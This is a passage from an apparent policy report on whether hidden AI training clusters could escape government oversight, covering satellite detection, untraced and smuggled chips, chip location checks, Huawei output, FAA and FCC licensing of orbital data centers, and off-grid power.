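| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power, at 1 kW each | What shows from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment | High, though disguise could still defeat a search |
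| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Fairly high without disguise |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | Very low |

The 10 MW threshold is based largely on a single program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The reference cluster uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 10 MW would power only 5,000 to 6,700 of them. Satellites might therefore spot sites about as small as the 5,000-chip ones that worry Scher and Thiergart. More efficient chips will let clusters with more computing power stay below 10 MW. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

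### How many chips are missing

Koopmanschap and Barten take their global figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities it had located held 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not tied to a specific company, leaving "on the order of a million". They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and it is ten times the size of the reference cluster.

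The 20.2 million figure almost certainly counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which also implies a total of about 20 million. The comparison with the reference cluster is therefore fair. If the figure counted physical chips, a million of the newest would equal several million H100-equivalents.

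The 15% figure is less certain. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which located 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 US sites when the world total was about 15 million. Of a world total of 20.2 million, the same sites would hold 12%. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a correction to its ownership data on 15 April 2026. Epoch had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated both the "other" category and the total by about a million H100-equivalents. That is as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the missing chips. If they used the older data, correcting it would lower the 4.5 million to about 3.5 million and probably shrink the untraced part too.

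These figures describe the end of 2025, however, and Nvidia's 2026 output alone exceeds the whole stock at that date. If 5% of the world's chips were still untraceable at the end of 2026, that would be more than 2 million H100-equivalents. But they would be spread among many owners, most of them presumably ordinary businesses that Epoch has never heard of, whereas a hidden reference cluster requires one owner with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

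### What smugglers have managed

Smuggling into China is the best evidence of how many controlled chips a determined buyer can get. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute.

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators detect about 25% of the volume, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the amount each sells, which gave 700,000. The detection rate matters most, and Epoch based it partly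 on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are lower but overlap. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade records also suggest a large flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

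Two alleged cases approach or exceed the size of the reference cluster. US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, which passed servers on to China through brokers. Epoch converts the full amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifies only $510 million of hardware that reached China, in April and May 2025, but Epoch assumes that at least half the total did, or about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

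The other case is Megaspeed, which the US government put on its Entity List in November 2026. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 exist and went elsewhere, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Neither allegation had been through a trial when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. The proven cases are much smaller. The Hao Global plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

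These cases suggest that export controls alone might not keep 100,000 H100-equivalents from an operator at sea. But smugglers have advantages in China that they would not have in supplying a ship. Reselling controlled chips is legal there, so dealers can advertise, and they have many buyers, most of them small. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The largest known dealer, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of hardware in roughly three months of 2025, or about 18,000 H100-equivalents at the prices Epoch uses. The operator of a reference cluster would have to buy more than five times as much without attracting attention.

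The smuggled chips probably also overlap with the missing million. Epoch's ownership data did not list them as Chinese until 30 April 2026, so before then most were presumably in the "other" category. If Koopmanschap and Barten's million includes them, perhaps two-thirds of it is already in use in Chinese data centers.

### Checking where a chip is

A government could catch smuggled chips sooner if each chip could prove its own location. Scher and Thiergart describe how this would work. The chip exchanges signed messages with servers in known places, and each server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond proves that the chip is within

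300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

of the server. A chip on a ship in mid-ocean could not fake a quick reply. The weak point is the private key with which the chip signs its messages. Anyone who extracted it could put a different device near the server to answer in the chip's place.

Ansari found in April 2026 that existing US controls depend on officials verifying who uses a chip after sale and noticing when it passes through a third country, but give them no way to do either. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

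An operator could disconnect the cluster. Officials would know that the chips had gone missing, but not where they were or what they were doing. Requiring chips to get regular permission to keep working would be a stronger control. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits each hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the chip needs a new licence to continue. Ten thousand such circuits would take about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. No working prototype exists, and chips already sold would lack the circuits, so a cluster built in the next few years could avoid them.

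### Why one delivery might not be enough

Without built-in licences, a seller loses most of its control over chips once they arrive, but keeps some because the operator may need replacements when chips fail. If chips failed as fast as Forethought assumes for orbit, 38% in five years, the reference cluster would lose about 4% of them during a 165-day training run. An operator could cover that loss by buying 5,000 spare H100-equivalents at the start. Failures would therefore give suppliers little power over a single run, but more over an operator who wanted to keep the cluster for years.

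New generations of chips matter more. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. To keep the same share of the world's new compute, a reference cluster would need 250,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 625,000 after two. Epoch's figures imply that the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, already has about 1.2 million, more than ten times what the reference cluster would start with.

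Whether refusing chip sales gives governments continuing control depends on what they fear. An operator who wants to compete with the leading companies has to keep buying chips, and a government can refuse each purchase. But an operator who wants one model with a particular dangerous ability can stop after the first delivery. As the compute needed for that ability falls, an ageing cluster becomes more useful for building such a model, even as it falls behind the frontier.

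### China's own chips

The main objection to the chokepoint argument is that China makes AI chips without American permission. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but enough for nearly nine reference clusters.

Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. US and allied controls keep ASML's best machines out of China, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Software is another difficulty. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to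 Nvidia chips. The Chinese company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

Much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls tightened in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of the year's 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind that suits one stage of inference. Only about 240,000 combine Huawei's newest design with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the reference cluster would need 200,000 of those.

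A cluster of nearly that size already runs on Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a $6.4 billion site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and computing equipment that draws 170 megawatts. Builders cleared the land in October 2023, and a third building began operating in August 2026. Epoch tracked the work in satellite images and judged that a building was operating when the fans on its cooling towers blurred. The site is on land in China, so it shows only that enough chips exist.

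Whether a single cluster could get enough chips depends on the absolute number available, not on how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 even without foreign memory, enough for ten reference clusters. The comparison with Nvidia does matter in a race between the United States and China, and there Huawei is far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output.

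The American veto over chips therefore cannot stop China from supplying a cluster, though the operator would then depend on Beijing. Chinese companies already compete for every Ascend chip. To equip a ship or a platform, Beijing would have to take most of a year's best chips from its own industry, when it could run them on its own territory without risk from a foreign navy. An independent operator could not expect China to supply it, and would have to get its chips on the grey market.

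### What would settle the question

A fuller count of the world's chips would help most. Epoch has located 44% of AI compute from public sources, and intelligence agencies can presumably locate more. If investigators could show that no unidentified owner held more than a few tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, they could rule out a reference cluster built from existing chips. They would need to make that search only once if an agreement tracked new chips from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

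The Supermicro prosecution could show how many smuggled chips a single buyer can collect. If the evidence at trial traced 100,000 H100-equivalents to one site, it would prove that smugglers can equip a cluster before anyone stops them. If the servers went to hundreds of customers, we could infer little about the risk of a hidden cluster from the estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips and Chinese memory, with enough published detail for outsiders to check the claim, would show that China's hardware is good enough for frontier training. Until then, the figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei describes only theoretical computing power. A customer who took 100,000 of them to sea would rely on software that DeepSeek could not get to work even with Huawei's engineers on site.

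## Licences for launches, radio spectrum and ground stations

An operator with enough chips for the reference cluster could load them onto a ship and leave port with little more than a ship's registration and a radio licence. Putting the same chips into orbit takes six steps, and an official can refuse permission at most of them. The table lists the steps for an American company in roughly chronological order.

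| Step | Who can refuse | Grounds | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload review and launch licence | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Public safety, national security, foreign policy, treaty obligations | One-time for each satellite, and needed again for replacements |
| Spectrum licence | FCC | The public interest, in practice mainly interference and debris | Continuing |
| International filing | Nobody outright, but other countries can object through the ITU | Interference | Continuing, though the ITU cannot enforce it |
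| Registration | Nobody | None | One-time |
| Ground-station licence | FCC, or the regulator where the station stands | Interference, security | Continuing |
| Market access | Each country served | Whatever its law allows, including local ownership rules | Continuing |

### Payload review and launch

The FAA licenses launches from US territory and launches that American companies carry out abroad. Before it issues a licence, it checks that the satellite's owner has the other permits it needs. It also consults the Defense and State Departments on whether the launch would endanger public safety, harm US national security or foreign policy, or breach the country's international obligations. In 2016 the FAA used this review to clear a Moon lander proposed by the startup Moon Express, although no agency had rules for private lunar missions. Orbital data centers are in a similar position today,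 so the FAA could ask what a satellite's chips are for if either department thought it mattered to national security.

The FAA's payload review has gaps. It excludes the US government's own payloads and any aspect of a payload that the FCC or the Commerce Department regulates. The FAA can approve a whole class of similar payloads at once, so one favourable decision could cover hundreds of satellites. Once a satellite has separated from the rocket, the FAA can only withhold approval for the next launch.

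Launching chips into space does not require an export licence, because US export regulations do not treat a launch as an export, though they do treat shipping a satellite to a foreign launch site as one. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would presumably still apply to the operator's customers.

Launch sites have their own limits, set mainly by environmental reviews. Current approvals allow 25 Starship flights a year from SpaceX's base in Texas, 44 from pad 39A at Kennedy Space Center and 76 from Cape Canaveral, for a total of 145, the figure Forethought used. The FAA cleared the Kennedy pad at about the time the FCC accepted SpaceX's application for orbital data centers, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*. If the FAA approves the 100 flights a year it is considering for Texas, the total will rise to 220.

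### The Starmind order

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026, and the agency's Space Bureau granted most of the application on 25 November in order DA 26-1273. SpaceX may operate up to a million satellites in six bands of orbits, at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, according to *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. Because the bureau acted on the commissioners' behalf, the objectors can still ask the full commission to review the decision.

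Starmind satellites will exchange data with each other, and with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, mainly by laser. The radio licence covers only the links for tracking and controlling the satellites when the lasers fail, in two slices of the Ka-band (18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz down to Earth and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz up). SpaceX must not interfere with other users of those frequencies and cannot demand protection from interference by them. If another operator sends evidence of interference, SpaceX must stop transmitting at once and fix the problem. It must also coordinate with federal agencies responsible for national security and safety of life before it uses the lower band.

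The FCC was stricter about debris. It accepted SpaceX's plan for satellites below 600 kilometres, which would steer themselves down to burn up over the ocean at the end of their service. SpaceX wanted the option of moving higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun, but the FCC found too little evidence that this would be safe. SpaceX must file a complete debris plan before it launches any Starmind satellite above 600 kilometres.

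The order also sets deadlines, which Smith (2026) reports from its text in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by 25 November 2033, 10% of the total by the same date in 2035, 50% by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Missing any of these deadlines would void the authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX had asked to have no deadlines but withdrew that request in October.

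On SpaceX's own numbers, the current limits on Starship flights would make the second deadline hard to meet. Each satellite has solar panels that generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At the 100 gigawatts per million tonnes that SpaceX assumed in its application, such a satellite would weigh about 2.5 tonnes, and a Starship carrying 150 tonnes could lift 60 of them. The first 100,000 satellites would therefore need

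100,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,670 flights,

or about eleven and a half years at 145 flights a year and seven and a half at 220. SpaceX has nine years. Forethought's heavier satellites would cut the load to about 14 per flight, and the same 100,000 would take 50 years. The last deadline is harder still, since launching half a million satellites between 2038 and 2040 would take more than eleven flights a day even at SpaceX's weights. The company would need many more launch approvals, from the FAA or from other governments, or else an extension from the FCC.

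Neither the deadlines nor the flight limits would delay a cluster of the size that matters for frontier training. The reference cluster would need 600 to 800 Starmind satellites, less than 0.1% of the number the FCC has authorised. SpaceX could launch them in about a dozen flights and run them for years before losing its licence for missing a deadline.

### What the FCC refused to consider

Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC on 6 March to deny the application. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed ten days later, defended the plan as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing. The FCC rejected all three petitions. It considered the conditions on interference sufficient to address Viasat's objection. On concerns about crowding, it said that its rules do not limit the number of satellites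 in similar orbits and that it would not set a limit when deciding a single application.

Other objections failed because the FCC considered them outside its remit. Astronomers had warned that waste heat from the satellites would spoil infrared observations, but heat is not a radio transmission. The FCC held that US environmental law does not require it to review activities in space, and that the effects of launches are the FAA's responsibility. It also set aside arguments about whether the satellites could shed their heat, whether the business made economic sense, and whether the project would contribute to a space race. Smith reports that the American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC ought to consider optical astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

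The FCC excused SpaceX from the usual round in which competing applicants settle how to share spectrum, and from posting a financial bond. It also set later deadlines. The Secure World Foundation and DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, argued that together these waivers removed every legal safeguard for an unproven technology. The FCC answered that it had often waived the same rules for untested ideas, and that nothing limits the number of waivers in one application. SpaceX must still coordinate with other users of the spectrum and gains no priority over them.

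Published accounts of the order describe terms on radio, orbits, debris and deadlines, but mention no condition on how SpaceX or its customers use the computing power. SpaceX must report to the FCC twice a year on near-collisions, failed satellites and use of the Ka-band link. Under the reported terms, it would not have to disclose which chips a satellite carries, who rents them or whether they are used to train models.

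The FCC found the project to be in the public interest partly because it would strengthen the American position in AI. That benefit has nothing to do with radio, yet the FCC refused to weigh several harms because they had nothing to do with radio. An objector who argued that Starmind would make training runs harder to inspect would probably have received the same answer as the astronomers.

Later applicants will face a procedure that leaves even less room for such an argument. Under *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a new rulebook adopted in July, the FCC presumes that an application that complies with the rules is in the public interest. Officials look more closely only in seven situations, and the satellite's purpose is not one of them. The seven include waiver requests, foreign ownership, foreign satellites that would serve the United States, and possible conflicts with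 federal users.

### Lasers

The ITU's rules define radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz, and national spectrum licences follow that definition. Satellite lasers typically use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.55 micrometres, so their frequency is

3 × 10^8 m/s ÷ 1.55 × 10^-6 m ≈ 1.9 × 10^14 Hz,

or about 190,000 gigahertz, more than 60 times the limit. They need no spectrum licence from the FCC or anyone else. Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh* describes the resulting design as closer to a distributed computer than to a traditional satellite network, with radio as a secondary control channel.

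This weakens the FCC's control over Starmind. If the FCC revoked Starmind's licence, SpaceX would lose the backup link, but the lasers would still carry commands in and finished models out. The data would reach the ground by radio through Starlink, whose satellites the FCC licenses separately. Suspending those licences would be far more effective, but it would also cut off millions of broadband customers and much of the US military's satellite traffic, so the government would presumably do it only in an emergency.

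An operator could in principle avoid radio by pointing lasers at telescopes on the ground. Cloud would interrupt the link, though a training run could tolerate some cloudy days. The operator could also lose a satellite for good if its laser stopped pointing accurately, which is why SpaceX asked for a backup. A satellite without radio would have no FCC licence that could be revoked. It would still be subject to FAA review, which could then cover its communications too, because the exemption for aspects the FCC regulates would no longer apply.

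Operators may not need to take that risk, because the FCC wants to make radio links for unusual missions easier to get. It had to waive its own frequency table to authorise Starmind's control links, since it had not yet decided whether the existing category covers them. In March it circulated a draft proposing spectrum for spacecraft that do something other than telecommunications (Greenberg Traurig, *FCC Circulates Draft "Weird Space Stuff" NPRM to Expand Spectrum Access*, 2026). In September it sought comment on three more bands that could be used to control spacecraft (National Law Review, *FCC Download*, 2026).

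### International filing and registration

The FCC files an American operator's planned network with the ITU on its behalf, and the operator has seven years from the filing to start using the frequencies. For large constellations in the main commercial bands, it must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two years of the end of that period, half within five and all within seven. The FCC's dates for Starmind follow the same pattern. The penalties differ because the ITU only reduces a late operator's entry in its frequency register, in proportion to the number of satellites launched.

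Countries can also file for networks that no company has yet applied to build. The FCC says foreign governments commonly do this, and its new rulebook allows American applicants to do the same. A filing lists frequencies and orbits years before launch, which would give a treaty body early warning of a large constellation. It contains no information about chips, however, and a network linked only by lasers would not need a filing.

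After a launch, a 1975 convention requires the state of registry to send the United Nations the object's name, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its general function. There is no firm deadline. The United States usually describes the function with a stock phrase about practical uses such as weather or communications. The entry needs no one's approval, but it settles which government has jurisdiction over the satellite. States could agree to add a line about computing power without amending any national licence, but they would have to trust each other to report it honestly.

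### Ground stations

A gateway on US soil needs its own FCC licence, and the Starmind order requires SpaceX to obtain one before its satellites use the backup link to any gateway. The FCC has eased this requirement for most operators. In August 2025 it let companies that run ground stations for several satellite networks obtain a licence without naming a satellite, then add or drop satellites by notifying the agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts New Satellite Licensing Reforms* (2025). The 2026 rulebook goes further by letting a company whose ownership the FCC has already vetted start operating as soon as the agency publishes its application, provided that the company asks for no waivers and accepts interference from others. The FCC could still order a station to stop serving a particular satellite, but it would now often learn of the connection only when service began.

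Host countries regulate ground stations abroad, though satellites that relay data to each other can operate without any one station.

The same licences matter to data centers at sea. A barge far from any cable would probably use a satellite terminal, and the FCC licenses terminals on American ships. In 2022 it authorised SpaceX to serve moving terminals in US territorial waters and on US-registered vessels in international waters, according to Converge Digest's *FCC authorizes Ku-band service in motion for SpaceX and Kepler* (2022). A foreign-flagged barge would need its flag state's permission instead. The satellite operator can switch off the terminal on either kind of vessel, so the government that regulates the operator has some influence over ships that fly other flags.

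### Another country's licence

A company that disliked the FCC's terms could license its satellites in another country and ask the FCC for permission to serve the United States. The FCC's *Space Bureau and Office of International Affairs Seek Comment* (2026) counts more than 200 approved satellite systems, of which about a quarter have foreign licences. Britain and Canada licensed the most of these, and Gibraltar and Papua New Guinea also licensed some. Since 1997 the FCC has presumed that it should admit satellites licensed by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which include most countries, for the services that the United States opened to foreign competition.

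Even with the presumption, foreign operators generally have to meet the same technical requirements as American ones, and the FCC can refuse them on grounds of national security, law enforcement, foreign policy or trade. For services outside the WTO commitments, an applicant must show that American satellites can compete fairly in its home country and in every country at the other end of the link. It is unclear which test would apply to an orbital data center. Its links might count as an ordinary fixed satellite service, which the commitments cover, but governments negotiated those commitments in the 1990s without rented computing in mind. Mondaq's *FCC Seeks Comment On Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026) attributes the FCC's review of the whole policy to concern that American operators face growing barriers abroad.

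Governments can set conditions in return for access. Brazil charges foreign operators higher annual fees, Gulf states usually license only locally registered companies, and other countries require a local partner. The draft EU Space Act would add requirements for operators from outside the EU, which the European Commission could waive if it judged their home country's rules equivalent. The US government has objected to the draft.

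In December 2026 the FCC will vote on a proposal to treat foreign satellite companies as their home countries treat American ones. *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the proposal asks for comment, so a vote in favour would start a consultation without restricting anyone yet. If the FCC eventually adopted such a rule and a country attached AI conditions to Starlink's licence, the United States could impose similar conditions on that country's satellite operators. That would worry Canada or Luxembourg more than a country with no operators to protect.

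A larger weakness of market access as a control on computing is that landing rights cover only the signals a satellite exchanges with terminals in a country. A customer in Munich could send a request over ordinary cables to a gateway outside Germany, which would pass it up to orbit and return the answer the same way. The satellite would never transmit to Germany, so Germany could not block the service by refusing landing rights. The EU's AI Act and data law could still apply to the provider.

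Some operators need fewer of these licences. The FCC does not license satellites that the US Defense Department owns (Breaking Defense, *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining*, 2026), though companies that sell services to the military do need its approval. The FAA does not review government payloads, so a military-owned orbital data center could avoid both US reviews in which an outside agency could block it. Chinese projects need approval only from Chinese regulators unless they want foreign customers or ground stations.

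### Launches and terminals without permission

In December 2017 the FCC refused a licence to Swarm Technologies, a California startup that wanted to test four satellites about the size of a paperback book, because it feared they were too small for the US military's tracking network to follow reliably. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. This is the clearest known case of a US company launching satellites after its own regulator had refused permission. The FAA had no role because an Indian agency conducted the launch, and that agency did not enforce American radio law.

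The FCC fined Swarm $900,000 and required several years of closer supervision, but in 2019 it licensed the company's constellation of 150 satellites. SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021. A fine of that size would be 0.03% of the $3 billion cost of the reference cluster's chips. However, the cluster would need many flights, and by the second one every launch company and government would know about the first. A foreign launch provider that helped could also lose American customers and parts, which is a stronger deterrent than the fine.

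SpaceX has restricted Starlink in some countries that have not licensed it, but not in others. Iran complained to the ITU that terminals were operating on its territory without permission. In 2023 and 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board repeatedly asked the United States and Norway, which had filed Starlink's frequencies, to have the terminals disabled. The service continued, and Iran later turned to jamming. In India, SpaceX stopped taking advance orders in 2021 after the government objected. In October 2025 it said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. SpaceX can evidently find and cut off terminals by location. Whether it does so depends on its own interests and the wishes of the US government, which favoured Iranians' use of Starlink.

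### Which permissions could carry a condition on AI

As of the end of November 2026, none of the six steps appears to include a condition on AI training, but existing licences show that governments can add one to some of them.

The payload review is the easiest place to start, because the FAA already has to consider national security and foreign policy, and federal law lets officials observe companies joining payloads to rockets at the integration site. The FAA could ask for the number of chips on board and the owner's name, and refuse launches that would take a constellation past an agreed size. This would work well for a treaty limiting how much computing a state may put into orbit. It would not reveal what the chips did after launch or cover American satellites launched from abroad.

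A condition on use would have to attach to a continuing licence. The closest American model is the Commerce Department licence that companies need to photograph the Earth from orbit, under which the government can order them to limit what they photograph for reasons of national security. An equivalent licence for computing would need a new law, and could require an operator to report large training runs or to stop one. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* reports that Congress has tried for nearly a decade to pass general legislation on new commercial activities in space, and that an executive order has asked the Commerce Department to study how to regulate them. The department also runs the chip export controls, so it already employs people who know how to count AI chips.

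The FCC might try to impose such a condition under its existing powers. It has acted on national security grounds before, most clearly in 2021, when it revoked China Telecom's right to operate in the United States. A federal appeals court upheld that decision. The FCC's new rulebook also lets other expert agencies handle part of a satellite application. But the Mondaq article on orbital data centers questions how far the FCC's authority extends beyond activities that centre on radio, and the Starmind order gives an operator a good argument that it does not extend to computing. Having just declined to consider heat, the FCC would probably have to explain to a court why it could regulate a training run.

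Britain would need less new law. Its Outer Space Act of 1986 lets ministers license satellite operations as a whole, attach conditions that protect national security, and inspect the operator's equipment and documents. A minister could require an operator to declare its training runs, but inspectors could visit only the control room. The companies closest to building large orbital data centers are American and Chinese, and neither government has shown interest in asking them to declare training runs.

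## Power for offshore, remote and orbital data centers

The reference cluster needs 150 to 200 megawatts for as long as it runs, wherever it is. On land, most operators buy their electricity from a utility, which leaves records that a government can read. An operator at sea, in a desert or in orbit has to generate its own. The table shows what it would take to generate 150 megawatts from each source.

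| Source | Equipment or fuel for 150 MW | Who must still supply or license something | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | High-voltage line and substation | Utility, grid operator, local authorities | The line, and the load in the utility's records |
| Gas turbines on land | Five truck-mounted 35 MW turbines | Gas supplier, pipeline owner, air-quality regulator | Turbines, exhaust, pipeline |
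| Gas turbines at sea | 650 tonnes of liquefied gas a day | Gas exporter, tanker owner, flag state | Tankers |
| Solar panels and batteries | 700 MW of panels, 12 GWh of storage | Manufacturers (once), host state | 7.5 to 15 km² of panels |
| Offshore wind | About 20 turbines of 15 MW, plus storage or backup | Turbine maker (once), coastal state | Towers well over 100 metres high |
| Floating reactors | Three plants like Russia's | Nuclear regulator, fuel maker, usually international inspectors | A large moored vessel |
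| Solar panels in orbit | 240 MW of panels | Launch company and the regulators that license launches | The panels |

### What a government learns from a grid connection

A company that wants 150 megawatts from the grid has to apply years ahead. It must tell the utility where the site is, how much power it will draw and when, so that the utility can study whether its lines can carry the load. The wait in northern Virginia can be seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by Thomas, the head of Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects. Once the site is connected, the utility meters it and can cut it off. A 2025 Texas law, meant to prevent blackouts, lets the grid operator disconnect loads above 75 megawatts when electricity is short. A government with the same authority could stop a training run.

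A data center shows up in utility records as a high load that hardly changes between day and night, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that other customers have the same pattern. At 10 megawatts, a data center resembles a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, it resembles a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

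Someone therefore has to visit the suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think this would be straightforward, and expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. If a government refused, others could steal its grid data or measure grid activity themselves, as Wasil and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Economists already use electricity consumption to check official economic statistics. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulated data that a power meter outside the operator's control could also reveal a training run at a known site.

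The United States doesn't yet collect such records nationally. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or revise their rules for connecting large loads (Sidley, *FERC Launches Region-Specific Reform Initiative for Large-Load Interconnection and Co-Location*). It did not adopt a single national regime (Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues, 2026, *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*).

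In March, the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026), which compiles US energy statistics, began voluntary pilot surveys of data center energy use, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. In April it announced a mandatory national survey, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to order the EIA to set a standard reporting framework.

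Utility records don't cover a site that generates all its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider self-generation a fairly easy way to hide at any scale. The EIA's pilot surveys include questions about on-site generation, so a mandatory survey could fill part of this gap for operators who answer honestly.

### Gas turbines on land

Some data centers already operate without a utility. Thomas counts 59 US projects that plan about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, though only four sites, with about 2 gigawatts, were running in mid-2026. Most of the running capacity is at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. Vantage Data Centers' 132-megawatt site in Sterling, Virginia, is the closest match to the reference cluster. It has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility could not connect it for many years, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers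 Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

Power at these sites is less reliable than grid power. In July 2026 the turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours and the operator switched to diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). An outage that long would ruin a commercial service, but a training run can restart from its last saved state, so a 165-day run that lost a day would finish a day late.

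An operator on land still needs fuel and permission to burn it. Thomas traced many of the projects through air-quality permits, which often name the turbine model and its capacity, and checked them against satellite images. In New Mexico, the state's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt plant that was to power a site for OpenAI and Oracle, and the site will now probably miss its 2027 opening. A 2025 Ohio law, by contrast, gives plants of this kind a decision within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing and no duty to consult local officials. The host government therefore largely decides how much oversight an off-grid site on land escapes.

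Turbine makers might seem to be a chokepoint, since they have sold years of output in advance. Jaffe (2026) reports in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* that GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and is quoting delivery in 2031. A Mitsubishi executive says in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that delivery times have reached five years.

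A 150-megawatt site does not need the large turbines that utilities are queuing for. GE says it can install its truck-mounted 35-megawatt model in 14 days, and it has shipped more than 350 of them. ProEnergy rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines as 50-megawatt generators, three of which would be enough. Latitude Media reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects annual output of turbines and close substitutes to rise by more than 80% by 2030.

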